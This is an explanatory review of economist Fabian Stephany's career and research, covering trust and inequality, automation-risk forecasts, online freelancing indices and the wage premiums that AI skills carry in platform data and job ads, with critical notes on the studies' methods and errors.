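# Fabian Stephany: his career in economics and his research on AI and work

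## Economics training and early work in Vienna

Fabian Stephany is an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a department of the University of Oxford. He studies how artificial intelligence changes the skills employers look for, what those skills pay and whom employers hire. His earliest traceable work comes from Vienna, where between 2015 and 2018 he wrote about family size, trust between strangers and the automation of jobs.

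Three terms from labour economics help in following Stephany's work. A *substitute* is a technology or skill that replaces another and so lowers demand for it. For example, a railway station that installs ticket machines needs fewer ticket clerks. A *complement* makes another technology or skill more useful and so raises demand for it. A café that buys a good espresso machine has more reason to look for someone who can use one. A *wage premium* is the extra pay that goes with a skill when other measured characteristics are equal. If two waiters have the same age, schooling and experience, but one speaks Italian and earns 5% more, the premium on Italian is 5%. If the Italian speaker is also more charming, part of that 5% may be pay for charm, which was not measured.

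### Education

Stephany holds a PhD and other degrees in economics and social science statistics. The Oxford Internet Institute's biography and *Fabian Stephany, Dr*, a profile from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, both mention Università Bocconi in Milan and the University of Cambridge, but neither says which university awarded the doctorate. The best clue is in *Who are Your Joneses?* (Stephany, 2016), which lists his affiliations as Cambridge and the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU). This doesn't establish that either awarded the PhD, since researchers often sign papers from places where they only visit or teach. The awarding university, thesis title, year and supervisor all remain unconfirmed.

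The earliest dated record of Stephany's research is in demography. In December 2015, he and Maria Rita Testa gave a talk on education and the number of children people intend to have, at a Vienna conference that the Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research centre there, later listed. The talk grew into a review, *The educational gradient of fertility intentions* (Testa and Stephany, 2017), which pooled 86 studies from 13 European countries to see where and when better-educated people plan larger families.

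### Inequality among people of the same age

Earlier studies had found that people in countries with more income inequality tend to trust others less. In *Who are Your Joneses?* Stephany criticized such studies for rarely specifying whom people compare themselves with. A 20-year-old student probably sees a 40-year-old manager's salary as something to aspire to, not as an injustice, but may see a classmate's higher income as unfair. If so, the inequality that reduces trust is partly inequality among people of about the same age, the "Joneses" one tries to keep up with, and a single national figure does not capture it.

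So he calculated a figure for each age. The incomes came from a 2009 European Union survey of household living conditions. For every year of age from 18 to 80 he computed a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). Each coefficient covers an eleven-year window, so the one for 30-year-olds uses everybody from 25 to 35. The formula, which he took from the economist Branko Milanovic, is

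$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\,\rho$$

where σ is the standard deviation of income in the group, μ is the mean income and ρ is the correlation between people's incomes and their rank in the income order. (In the article Stephany labels σ the variance and ρ the covariance. That is a slip, as the formula does not work with either.)

If incomes in a group are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 euros a month, the mean is 1,000. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, or about 577 here. Rank rises linearly with income, so ρ is 1. The Gini is then 1/√3 × 577/1,000 × 1, or about 0.33, close to the German national figure of 0.34.

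The figures for age groups differ a good deal from the national ones. Sweden's national figure was 0.30, but its age groups ranged from about 0.26 to 0.33, with the oldest group highest. Bulgaria's age groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.41.

Stephany then combined these coefficients with the 2010 European Social Survey, in which 22,089 people in 22 countries rated from 0 to 10 how far they thought most people can be trusted. He used an ordered logit model to estimate how the odds of a more trusting answer shift with inequality, adjusting for age, sex, education, work, family situation and whether the person was born in the country.

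When national inequality is the only inequality measure in the model, its coefficient is −12.17. This is the change in log-odds for a full unit of Gini, which is more than the gap between any two countries. For a gap of 0.1, slightly more than that between Sweden and Bulgaria, the odds of a more trusting answer fall by about 70%. Age-group inequality on its own has a coefficient of −1.16. When the model includes both measures, the coefficient is −10.41 for national inequality and −0.41 for age-group inequality. A gap of 0.1 in age-group inequality then corresponds to odds about 4% lower.

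The argument depends on the −0.41 estimate, which is weak. Its standard error is 0.23, which puts it about 1.8 standard errors from zero, short of the usual 5% threshold, although the published table marks it as passing. The results also lost significance when Stephany narrowed the window to a single year of age. Because the data cover one point in time, they cannot show whether inequality erodes trust or distrustful societies become more unequal. Stephany acknowledged this and called for studies that follow people over time. The descriptive finding, that an unremarkable national average can hide large gaps within age groups, is much better supported than the finding about trust.

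### Agenda Austria

By 2017 Stephany was publishing with Agenda Austria, a Viennese think tank. The first of these papers, *United in Diversity?* (Braesemann and Stephany, 2017), continued his work on trust. It examined social capital, meaning the trust and ties that help people cooperate, across Europe's regions. It was number 7 in the think tank's working paper series, and number 9, from the same year, dealt with trust in groups. Stephany wrote both papers with Fabian Braesemann, who has a similar post at the OII.

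His exact role at Agenda Austria is unclear. The title page of working paper number 13, from February 2018, lists him under both Agenda Austria and WU. HIIG says he worked for the think tank and for international bodies as an economist and self-employed data scientist, but gives no job title or dates.

### How many Austrian jobs could machines take over?

Stephany's first paper on automation was number 13, *Back to the Future* (Lorenz and Stephany, 2018), which set out to explain why economists' estimates of the number of jobs at risk differed so widely. His co-author, Hanno Lorenz, had been a project leader at the think tank since 2013, according to his CV (Agenda Austria, *Mag. Hanno Lorenz*, 2018).

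The disagreement began with a forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. At a 2013 workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine learning experts labelled 70 of 703 US occupations as open to computerisation or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to label the rest, and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability of computerisation above 70%. Two later estimates for Austria also relied on the workshop's labels. Another economist transferred the US results to Europe and got 54% for Austria, and then Melanie Arntz and two colleagues got 12%.

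Arntz and her colleagues argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, so a forecast that treats them as identical exaggerates the danger. Lorenz and Stephany suspected that the explanation was instead the choice of statistical model.

To test this, they ran their own online survey between 7 December 2017 and 7 January 2018. The 35 respondents were 21 machine learning and AI experts and 14 people from Austrian companies. The survey spread partly through two Vienna meetups and then by word of mouth, so the sample was not random. For each of the 100 most common occupations in Austria, the experts answered yes or no to whether algorithms or mobile robots would substitute its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". For bookkeeping clerks 93% said yes, for heavy truck drivers 79%, for software developers 36%, for lawyers 30% and for childcare workers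 3%.

Lorenz and Stephany matched these answers to an OECD survey in which workers report how often they do about forty tasks, from selling things to reading books. Only the German part of the survey recorded occupations in enough detail, so they fitted their models to German workers and predicted the exposure of 2,051 Austrians.

Everything turns on how the 35 opinions enter the model. One way is to keep only the occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, and to code them 1 for yes and 0 for no. That leaves 45 of the 100. A logit model then gives each worker a probability

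$$P(y=1\mid X) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta' X}}$$

where X stands for the worker's tasks, education, firm and so on, and β for the weights the model learns. The other way, a fractional model, uses the same curve but takes the share of experts who said yes, so that software developers enter as 0.357 and not at all as a yes or a no.

The logit model was fitted only to clear cases, so its predictions clustered near 0 and 1, with the upper cluster above the 70% threshold for high risk. The fractional model was fitted to data that included the experts' uncertainty, so its predictions clustered around the middle and few exceeded the threshold. The logit model classed 45% of Austrian jobs as high risk and the fractional model 12%, although the country and the experts were the same.

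The final version of the study, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, which appeared in the journal *Empirica*, pushed this further by moving the agreement threshold as well:

| Model | How the experts' answers and workers' tasks enter | Austrian jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Occupations with at least 90% agreement | 57% |
| Logit | Occupations with at least 75% agreement | 45% |
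| Logit | Occupations with at least 50% agreement | 24% |
| Fractional | Share of yes answers, same typical tasks for everyone in an occupation | 20% |
| Fractional | Share of yes answers, each worker's own tasks | 12% |

The bottom two rows show that Arntz and her colleagues were also partly right, since ignoring the differences between workers in the same occupation raises the share from 12% to 20%. This led Lorenz and Stephany to revise their explanation of the gap between forecasts. In 2018 they had attributed it largely to the model rather than to tasks, and they repeated this in a 2021 preprint, *The Future of Employment Revisited*. By 2023, with Jan Kluge of Agenda Austria as third author, they attributed the gap to both. They also changed the subtitle, replacing the claim that model selection "determines" the forecasts with the claim that it "affects" them.

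Their preferred estimate also changed. In 2018 they judged that the logit model, which produced the figure of 45% of Austrian jobs, fit better, but their criterion cannot properly compare models fitted to different outcomes and different samples. In 2023 they tested both models on new data. The fractional model's predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.68, and the logit model's at slightly above 0.6. This comparison is also imperfect because the two models predict different things, but it led Lorenz and colleagues to call the fractional model's lower shares more plausible.

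### The claim about professional work

Under both models, clerical work was the most exposed and professional work was among the least exposed. Calculator use was associated with high exposure and report writing with low exposure. The summary on the 2018 paper's cover mistakenly describes professionals as "prone to digital change" because it omits the word "less". Lorenz and colleagues recommended teaching, healthcare and similar fields as "a sustainable choice for future generations seeking job security in unsteady times".

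Later advances in AI have weakened the broad version of this claim. The experts answered before OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and the *Empirica* article still relied on those answers when it came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Language models now write software, draft reports and work through long technical documents, all of which involve the complex information processing that was supposed to be less exposed. The panel underestimated the technology's ability to do the work of software developers, and probably that of journalists (27% yes) too. Its answers on childcare workers, cooks and hairdressers look more accurate.

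The logit result also covered little professional work. Only seven professional occupations reached 75% agreement: primary, secondary and university teachers, specialist doctors, social workers, architects and musicians. Software developers, lawyers, journalists, economists and engineers did not, so the logit model was not trained on them. The fractional model included them, and the ranking held, but its estimates still reflected only what the panel believed in the winter of 2017.

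The survey covered tasks rather than jobs, so it does not show whether professionals have lost work as a result. The ten years it covers end at the turn of 2027 to 2028. Lorenz and colleagues described their estimates as "at best, an upper bound" on the effects in the labour market, because they leave out costs, legal obstacles, customers who prefer a human and any new jobs. This holds only if the experts did not underrate the technology, but they underrated it for some occupations.

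### Advisory and private-sector work

Much less is recorded about Stephany's work outside research. HIIG lists the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the OECD in Paris among the organisations he has worked for. CSH's *Fabian Stephany*, a profile from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, adds the World Bank and a private-sector job as a senior data scientist. Neither source gives dates, projects or the name of the private employer, so it is unclear how much of this work belongs to the Vienna years. The only dated activity is a panel in Belgrade on 5 April 2019, where he discussed online labour in the Western Balkans at the UNDP's invitation. He would soon pursue research on online labour in Berlin and Oxford.

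## Berlin, Oxford and the measurement of online freelancing, 2019 to 2022

Stephany joined HIIG in Berlin as an associate researcher in 2019. He probably earned his doctorate at WU in Vienna. His profile at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank where he later became a fellow, lists a PhD in social science statistics from WU.

The HIIG and Bruegel profiles give neither the title nor the starting date of his first post at the OII, though HIIG describes him as an economist and social data scientist there. HIIG also lists two talks he gave at the OII in October and November 2019, but these don't establish that he already worked there. By June 2020 he was listing Oxford as his affiliation on articles.

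The two Oxford talks continued his Vienna work on trust and were about a study of trust among people who write software together. He wrote the study with Fabian Braesemann and Mark Graham, an internet geographer at Oxford.

In Berlin, Stephany worked on several projects, including one on how knowledge workers in Germany use AI applications in their organisations and another on sustainable digital entrepreneurship and the gig economy. In 2022 he helped organise discussions in Accra and Nairobi on fairer conditions for online gig workers. At Oxford he measured online freelancing, mostly with Vili Lehdonvirta and Otto Kässi, who had already built an index of it.

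### Why economists study freelancing platforms

On an online labour platform such as Upwork, a client posts a project, freelancers offer to do it, and the platform handles the contract, the billing and any dispute. Economists can therefore see what clients ask for, who offers it and at what price, all in one place. Stephany (2022), in *Closing the Digital Skill Gap*, compared this with two other online sources:

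| Source | Skills in demand | Skills on offer | Prices | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online job vacancies | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Networking sites such as LinkedIn | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Online labour platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

He also argued that freelancers respond faster than employees when demand shifts. A freelancer who learns a skill that is newly in demand can immediately charge clients worldwide for it, while an employee depends on what their employer will pay. Changes in the wider labour market may therefore show up first on platforms. But if freelancers behave differently from employees, they are a less reliable guide to what employees will do or earn.

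### The Online Labour Index 2020

The original Online Labour Index, launched in 2016, tracked new projects and tasks on five mainly English-language platforms: Fiverr, Upwork, Freelancer, PeoplePerHour and Amazon Mechanical Turk. It works much like official statistics on job vacancies. Software continuously collects the postings, and the index breaks them down by the client's country and by six occupations: software and technology, creative and multimedia, writing and translation, clerical work and data entry, sales and marketing support, and professional services. Stephany and his co-authors cite a 2018 article by Kässi and Lehdonvirta for the definitions of these groups.

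*Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi et al., 2021) described a new version of the index, which added three Spanish-language platforms (the Spanish sites of Freelancer, Twago and Workana) and three Russian-language ones (Freelance, Freelancehunt and Weblancer). Stephany and Kässi wrote the paper with Lehdonvirta and Uma Rani, who was at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

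Adding platforms raises the project count even if nobody is hiring more. The index corrects for this by *chain linking*. Suppose it stands at 180 on the day of the switch, when the old platforms carry 1,000 projects and the new ones 200. The combined 1,200 is set equal to 180, and only growth from there moves the index. If the total later rises 10% to 1,320, the index also rises 10%, to 198.

The new version also tracks freelancers' home countries over time. India's share rose from 25% in 2017 to 33% in 2021, and Bangladesh's from 10% to 15%. India, Bangladesh and Pakistan together supplied more than half of all freelancers.

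The third addition was an estimate of how many freelancers are women. An algorithm inferred the gender of 14,838 people on Upwork and PeoplePerHour from their first names and countries. The estimated share of women was about 39% overall, 41% in the United States and 28% in India. In software and technology, women made up a larger share of freelancers in India (about a quarter) than in the United States (about a fifth). Names are an imperfect guide to gender, and the sample came from only two platforms, so small differences between countries mean little.

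Online freelancing platforms carried roughly 90% more projects in early 2021 than in mid-2016. Stephany and colleagues give this as 10% a year, but 90% over about four and a half years is closer to 15% a year. Software and technology accounted for 43% of projects in 2021 and was the largest category in almost every country, even though the countries' economies differ widely. Stephany and colleagues inferred that most of the demand came from one industry, information technology, wherever the client was.

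The index counts postings, which do not show how many hours a project takes, what it pays or whether the client hired anyone. It covers countries but not regions within them. It also leaves out the big Chinese platforms, two of which, ZBJ and EPWK, had about 23 million registered workers each. Some of its fluctuations may have nothing to do with the economy. Stephany and colleagues suspected that growth spurts in spring and autumn reflected the platforms' own marketing.

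The public can explore the index on the Online Labour Observatory, a website Stephany helped create, which the OII and the ILO host together. It offers daily updates and free data downloads. The ILO's interest is in workers' rights. Platforms usually do not classify freelancers as employees, which leaves them without many employment protections, and they do not publish how many people regularly work through them. Stephany also contributed a chapter to the ILO's 2021 flagship report on digital labour platforms.

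### How many people work online?

The index tracks growth but does not count workers. In *How many online workers are there in the world?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) tried to estimate the number. They listed 351 platforms and found the number of registered workers for 162 of them, which came to 140 million. For the rest, they trained a machine learning model to predict the number from web traffic and Google searches. This added 23 million, for a total of 163 million registered accounts.

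Kässi and colleagues estimated that only 14 million of those accounts, or 8.6%, had ever completed a project, and that only 3.3 million, or 2%, had completed ten projects or earned $1,000.

Kässi and colleagues made two further corrections to convert accounts into people. In surveys, freelancers worked on 1.83 platforms on average, and dividing the 14 million accounts by that number gives 7.7 million. But 21% reported sharing an account or passing work on to others. Assuming two people per shared account, the researchers multiplied by 1.21 and estimated that 9.3 million people had ever worked on the platforms. The same steps turn the 3.3 million more active accounts into 2.2 million people.

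The total for registered accounts is fairly reliable because most of it comes from published figures. The prediction model was poor, with a correlation of 0.27 between its predictions and the true numbers on data held back for testing, but it supplied only a seventh of the total.

The estimate of how many people earn money is much less certain. The 8.6% is an average over seven platforms, where the share ranged from 0.2% to 36.8%. Using the median of 1.3% would give about 2 million accounts instead of 14 million, while Kässi and colleagues put the upper limit at 75 million. The March 2021 preprint of *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* gave different estimates of 19 million accounts with any work and 5 million with substantial work.

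The number of registered accounts is easily confused with the number of people who have found work. In *Closing the Digital Skill Gap*, Stephany cited the study for "more than 160 million workers engaged worldwide", but that figure counts registered accounts and is over ten times the estimated number that had ever completed a project.

### Freelancers in the first months of COVID-19

The pandemic was the first big test of the index. In theory, lockdowns could increase demand for online freelancers if freelancers substitute for people in the office (a "distancing bonus"), or the slump could reduce it if they complement business in general (a "downscaling loss").

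In *Distancing Bonus Or Downscaling Loss?* (2020), Stephany, Michael Dunn of Skidmore College, Steven Sawyer of Syracuse University and Lehdonvirta looked for both effects in the index and in 31 interviews with American freelancers on Upwork.

By mid-March 2020 demand for online freelancers was falling steeply. It began to recover in early April and by the end of the month was well above the level of previous years. Demand from American clients fell about two weeks later than demand from South Korea and Germany, but it fell further. By early May it was close to its old level. American demand for creative work and marketing shrank, while demand for software work held up.

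The interviews suggested worse conditions than the index did. Freelancers said that projects that used to attract five bids now drew more than thirty, and some were bidding below the minimum wage. Fewer than 40% had health care, and fewer than 40% had enough savings to last more than a few weeks. The interviews and the index can both be right if the number of competitors grew faster than the number of projects. New American accounts did increase, especially in software.

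Stephany and colleagues concluded that the downscaling loss "may be dominating", which fits March better than late April. Worldwide demand then reached a record in May and fell sharply over the summer, too late to be covered in the study, which came out in June. The timing makes the pandemic a plausible cause of the early swings, but the index cannot separate a distancing bonus from clients catching up on postponed projects.

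Stephany and Braesemann also worked with four others on the CoRisk-Index, which used data mining to track how companies in different industries assessed their risks from COVID-19.

### Which new skill pays for whom?

In his automation study with Lorenz, Stephany had examined the work that machines could take over. He then turned to what workers might learn in response. In a 2021 commentary, *One size does not fit all*, he argued that the value of a new skill depends on what a person already knows. He called platforms "laboratories" in which freelancers combine skills from different fields and sell them at one hourly rate. A data scientist, for example, sells statistics, programming and visualisation as a package.

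The numbers come from *When Does it Pay Off to Learn a New Skill?* (Stephany, 2020), a study he had first released the year before. He used 14,790 Upwork profiles listing 3,480 different skills. (A footnote gives 4,810 profiles, which looks like a slip.) He linked two skills whenever the same freelancer offered both, and gave the link more weight the more often this happened. An algorithm then grouped closely linked skills into fields such as 3D design, administrative support and data engineering.

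To put a price on a skill, he estimated

$$w_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{country}_i + \beta_2\,\log(\text{earned}_i) + \beta_3\,\text{diversity}_i + \beta_4\,\text{skill}_{i,j} + e_i$$

where *w* is the hourly wage that freelancer *i* asks for, "earned" is past income on the platform, "diversity" is the number of fields the person's skills come from, and *e* is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₄ is the wage premium on skill *j*, one of 13 popular programming languages. Across the whole sample, the premium was 52% for C++ and 23% for Python, while freelancers who listed Java asked for less than average.

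He then ran the model separately for each field, and the ranking changed. Among 3D designers, those who knew Java asked for more than twice as much as those who didn't, and Python brought no premium. Among data engineers, Python was worth more than Java.

The study compares different people at one moment and does not follow anyone who learned a language, so it cannot show whether learning Java would raise a designer's pay. The 3D designers who know Java may be unusual in other ways, for example because they build games as well as draw them, and could have charged more anyway. The wages are also what freelancers ask for, not what clients pay. And with 13 languages in seven fields, there are 91 premiums to estimate, so a few should look large by chance.

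Stephany acknowledged that the model was weak at establishing cause and effect, but he was less careful in the commentary, where he wrote that learning Python "increases worker wages significantly" in data engineering. His broader point, that the same skill goes with different pay in different fields, has better support than the premium for any one combination. He returned to this point with more data in *What is the Price of a Skill?* (2022).

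### Bruegel and the forecasting of training needs

Stephany wanted this kind of data to guide training policy. In *Is the workforce ready for the jobs of the future?*, a working paper Bruegel published in May 2022, he and the education researcher Rose Luckin argued that training lags behind what employers need, partly because nobody has precise descriptions of newly emerging jobs. For the short run, they proposed using freelancing data to monitor changes in the labour market. For the long run, they showed how data on students could reveal whether young people are developing abilities useful at work, even when teachers do not teach those abilities directly. They recommended using both kinds of data to plan education and training, so that people can retrain as often as they need to.

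Stephany made more specific proposals in *Closing the Digital Skill Gap*, published a month later. Public training bodies would locate a worker on the map of skills and suggest a nearby occupation with better prospects, and statisticians would use platform data to update official lists of occupations. Both proposals require access to the data. Bruegel's *Using online data to glimpse into the future of work* (2022), a follow-up post, criticised the European Union's proposed Data Act because public bodies would have to prove an emergency before compelling companies to share data. It called for a right to collect such data in the public interest, including by automated copying from websites.

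There is a stronger case for access to freelancing data than for relying on it alone. Platforms cover only work that people can deliver online, and the index suggested that much of the demand came from the IT industry. A training agency could learn a good deal from platform data about programmers and designers, but very little about nurses or electricians. Job vacancies cover those occupations better, though they seldom state the pay.

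Stephany became a non-resident fellow at Bruegel and joined its project on the future of work and inclusive growth. The project had commissioned the paper with funding from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. Bruegel does not give a starting date for the fellowship.

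## What makes a skill valuable: studies of AI skills and pay, 2022 to 2025

Stephany leads SkillScale, a research project at the OII on which skills gain value as technology changes. His fullest study of this question is *What is the Price of a Skill?*, written with Ole Teutloff of the University of Copenhagen. It appeared as a working paper in 2022 and later in the journal *Research Policy*. Stephany had already argued in *One size does not fit all* that a skill's value depends on what else a person can do, but that paper covered only 13 programming languages, while he and Teutloff tested the idea on 962 skills.

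### Putting a price on each skill

The data came from a large freelancing platform that asked not to be named. Stephany and Teutloff used 49,884 projects posted between 2014 and 2022 and completed by 25,170 freelancers in the United States. They kept only skills that came up in at least 20 projects. This study used the hourly rates of completed projects, whereas Stephany's earlier study had used the rates freelancers asked for.

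For each of the 962 skills they ran a separate regression:

$$\log(w_k) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{year}_k + \beta_2\,\text{occupation}_k + \beta_3\,\text{experience}_k + \beta_4\,\text{skill}_{j,k} + e_k$$

Here *w* is the hourly rate of project *k*, "occupation" is one of 12 categories such as design or legal work, and "experience" is the number of projects the freelancer had done before. As in Stephany's 2020 study, β₄ is the premium on skill *j*.

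Because the rate is in logarithms, β₄ approximates the percentage difference in the rate only when β₄ is small. Stephany and Teutloff report the machine learning coefficient of 0.40 as 40%, but the exact figure is *e*^0.40 − 1, or about 49%. Stephany's later studies use the same approximation.

Because the skills are priced one at a time, their premiums also overlap. A project that needs TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, will often need machine learning and Python too. The regression's estimate for TensorFlow therefore includes part of the value of those skills, so a freelancer who knows all three can't add up the three premiums.

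### Skills that combine well

Stephany and Teutloff suspected that a skill's premium depends on how well it complements other skills. To measure this, they built a network like the one in the 2020 study, but linked two skills only when a freelancer had used both in the same project, and dropped links too weak to distinguish from chance. The skills fell into seven communities: finance and legal, software and technology, marketing, design, audio and video, writing, and admin. The communities reflect how people use skills, so Microsoft Word fell under admin rather than software.

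They predicted that a skill would be worth more if it combined with many other skills, if its use was spread evenly across them, and if those skills were well paid.

To see how the three measures work, suppose a platform has only five skills. Video editing appears with animation in 10 projects, with translation in 10 and with voice recording in 10. Transcription appears with voice recording in 18 projects and with translation in 2. The premium is 20% for animation, 10% for translation and zero for voice recording.

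| Measure (invented figures) | Video editing | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complements | 3 | 2 |
| Diversity of complements | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average premium of complements | 10% | 5% |

Diversity is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which Stephany had used for incomes in Vienna. Here the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a skill's joint projects are spread over its complements. Video editing's joint projects are spread evenly, so its Gini is 0 and its diversity is 1. The 18 to 2 split for transcription gives a Gini of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.6. Video editing scores higher on all three measures, so it should pay better.

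In the real network, the value measure is the average premium of a skill's three closest neighbours. But a single very well-paid project that needs two skills raises the premiums of both, so the premiums would move together even if complementarity had no effect. Stephany and Teutloff therefore adjusted the neighbours' premiums to remove the influence of shared projects.

All three predictions held. Supply and demand alone explained 5% of the variation in premiums across the 962 skills. This rose to 10% with the communities added, 21% with the number of complements, 39% with their diversity and 46% with their value. If a skill's neighbours had premiums 10 percentage points higher, its own premium tended to be 7 or 8 points higher.

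Premiums were lower for skills that many freelancers offered and higher for skills that many projects needed. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of workers is −0.27, so 1% more workers goes with a premium about 0.27 percentage points lower. The article gives this effect as 27 percentage points, which can't be right when the average premium is 8%.

The premium on a skill also depended on who had it. Stephany and Teutloff assigned each freelancer to the community that most of their skills came from, and found that skills generally paid more outside their home community. Software and technology skills were worth seven times as much to marketing freelancers as to technology freelancers, and ten times as much to those in finance and law. (Multiples like these can be large simply because the premium among technology freelancers is small.)

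### The 21% premium on AI skills

Stephany and Teutloff labelled 42 skills as AI skills by hand, using a published list of keywords. About half of them appeared often enough for the study to estimate a premium, though the article gives the number as 21, 20 and 17 in different places. The average premium on these skills was 21%, compared with 8% for all skills. Machine learning had the highest premium at 40%, followed by TensorFlow at 38% and deep learning at 27%. The premium was 17% for data science, 8% for Python and 5% for Java.

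Most of these skills are for building AI systems, and a few, such as Java, are general programming skills. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The 21% is therefore weak evidence of what an accountant or a translator might gain from using a chatbot well.

AI skills had more complements than the average skill, and those complements were more diverse and much better paid. Demand for AI skills was also higher relative to supply. Between 2015–2018 and 2019–2022, the pay premiums for deep learning and TensorFlow rose along with demand relative to supply, while the premium for Java fell.

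The main objection to the 2020 study also applies here. People with AI skills may differ from other freelancers in unmeasured ways, such as having a mathematics degree. The regression controls for year, type of work and number of past projects, but the data don't include age, gender or education. The average freelancer in the sample had completed only two projects, so there was also little chance to compare the same person with and without a skill.

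In Stephany's 2020 study, the premium was 52% for C++ and 23% for Python, compared with 7% and 8% here. The two studies used different data, but part of the drop probably comes from this study comparing projects within the same type of work.

Stephany and Teutloff admit that they have "no real identification strategy", meaning no way to separate cause from correlation. They accept that deep learning may be a better skill to learn than data analytics, but not that learning it will raise someone's pay by 27%. This caution is right, but the article's abstract still uses causal language when it describes AI skills as "increasing worker wages by 21% on average".

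### AI skills and degrees in British job ads

Freelancers are a small and unusual part of the workforce, so Stephany then studied job advertisements. The data came from Lightcast, a company that collects ads from thousands of websites and lists the skills mentioned in each ad. A job counts as an AI job if its ad mentions at least one skill that Lightcast classifies as AI or machine learning.

In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023) used these data to test whether employers short of AI workers have begun to care more about skills and less about degrees. Matthew Bone works at the OII and the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation that supplied the data, and Eugenia González Ehlinger works at UNESCO in Paris. The study appeared in a journal in 2025. Its November 2024 version covers about eleven million British job ads from January 2018 to June 2024.

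Advertised pay for AI jobs was about 75% above the average. Much of this gap exists because AI jobs are concentrated in well-paid fields and places. Bone and colleagues found a premium of 23% after controlling for required education and experience, year, 12 regions, 16 industries and nine broad occupational groups. In the same model, the premium was 8% for a bachelor's degree, 13% for a master's and 33% for a PhD.

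Among AI jobs alone, the premium on degrees almost disappeared, although a small premium for master's degrees and PhDs reappeared after controlling for experience. The share of AI job ads with a formal education requirement fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023. Bone and colleagues concluded that employers had begun "skill-based hiring" for AI jobs, choosing people for what they can do rather than for their degrees.

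The fall in degree requirements is real but modest. Over the whole period, 33% of AI job ads still asked for formal education, compared with 12% of all ads. Because so few ads mention formal education, the comparison group without a requirement probably includes many jobs that graduates usually do, which would make a degree look less valuable than it is.

Unmeasured differences between firms are also a problem for the 23%. The model does not control for the employer, and a bank or technology company that pays everybody well may also be more likely to look for AI skills. The nine occupational groups are also very broad. The professional group, for example, includes both teachers and software developers. The existing controls cut the gap from 75% to 23%, so finer ones might well cut it further.

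The premium is also based on advertised wages, and the successful candidate may have negotiated different pay. It covers only the ads that stated a wage, which were 39% of the ads overall and 31% of the AI ads.

Bone and colleagues attributed the pattern to a shortage of AI workers. As evidence, they found that the AI premium was higher in occupations where a larger share of ads asked for AI skills. But the premium was no higher in occupations where that share had grown over the previous two years, where one would expect a new shortage to appear.

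### Which human skills do AI jobs ask for?

If AI takes over some tasks, other abilities may become more useful alongside it. In *Complement or substitute?* (2024), Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, including Stephany, looked for such abilities in about 30 million job ads from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand between 2018 and 2024. From earlier research, they chose seven groups of skills that should complement AI: analytical thinking, digital literacy, resilience, technical proficiency, ethics, working with others, and "self-efficiency", which includes self-motivation and self-discipline. They also chose four groups that AI might replace, among them customer service and reviewing text.

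In the ten million American ads, those for AI jobs were more likely to list skills from five of the seven groups of complementary skills, all but ethics and digital literacy. The odds that an ad listed at least one complementary skill were about 20% higher for AI jobs, after controlling for education, experience, year, region, industry and occupation. Among sales and office jobs, the odds were more than twice as high. Mäkelä and colleagues suggest that AI changes the work of sales and office workers more than that of the engineers who build it.

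The evidence on pay is much weaker. In a comparison of 9,990 AI ads with the same controls, ads that asked for resilience offered 5% higher pay, but none of the other six skill groups had a reliable premium. Pay was 4% lower for analytical thinking, 6% lower for self-efficiency and 11% lower for digital literacy. The digital literacy result may not mean much, because most of the ads in that group asked for "computer literacy", which an employer would be unlikely to request from a machine learning engineer.

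The label "resilience" can also mislead. The group includes courage, tenacity and ingenuity, but more than half of its mentions across the American ads were of tactfulness, so some AI employers may be paying extra for tact.

The abstract describes "meaningful wage premiums, particularly in managerial, sales or finance roles", but Mäkelä and colleagues judged they had too few ads to estimate premiums for those occupations separately. For management and finance, they show only that ads asking for certain skills tended to offer higher pay, without controlling for other factors.

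Mäkelä and colleagues also asked whether AI changes the demand for skills in jobs that don't involve it. Among American companies, when the share of AI job ads was 1 percentage point higher, the share of the company's other ads asking for complementary skills was 0.57 points higher, and the share asking for replaceable skills was 0.81 points lower. British, Australian and New Zealand companies showed a similar rise in demand for complementary skills but no reliable fall in demand for replaceable ones. In the United States, that fall nearly vanished when the researchers left out customer service. They acknowledge that the pattern may reflect long-standing differences between companies rather than the effect of adopting AI.

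### Remote work and other benefits

Employers can also use benefits to compete for workers. In *Beyond pay*, Stephany, Mira and Bone (2025) searched the text of about ten million American job ads from 2018 to mid-2024 for six kinds of benefit. AI jobs were twice as likely as other jobs to offer parental leave and almost three times as likely to offer remote work. Ads for AI jobs that offered parental leave or health benefits also advertised 12% to 20% higher pay than ads for AI jobs that didn't. The researchers concluded that employers were offering benefits in addition to high salaries rather than in place of them.

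A 2026 revision, *Pay and Beyond*, extended the data to the end of 2025. The AI premium had risen to almost 30%, after controls for industry, education, experience, state and time. AI jobs had grown from 1–1.5% of ads before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5%. They were still more likely to offer remote work and parental leave and to describe the workplace as inclusive, even with controls for salary and occupation. But they were no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition fees.

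The link between benefits and higher pay had mostly disappeared. By the end of the period, only wording about an inclusive workplace was associated with a growing AI premium. Since 2022, the premium had been smaller in ads that offered remote work, at both small and large firms. That would make sense if people would accept less pay to work from home, although the ads can't show whether they would.

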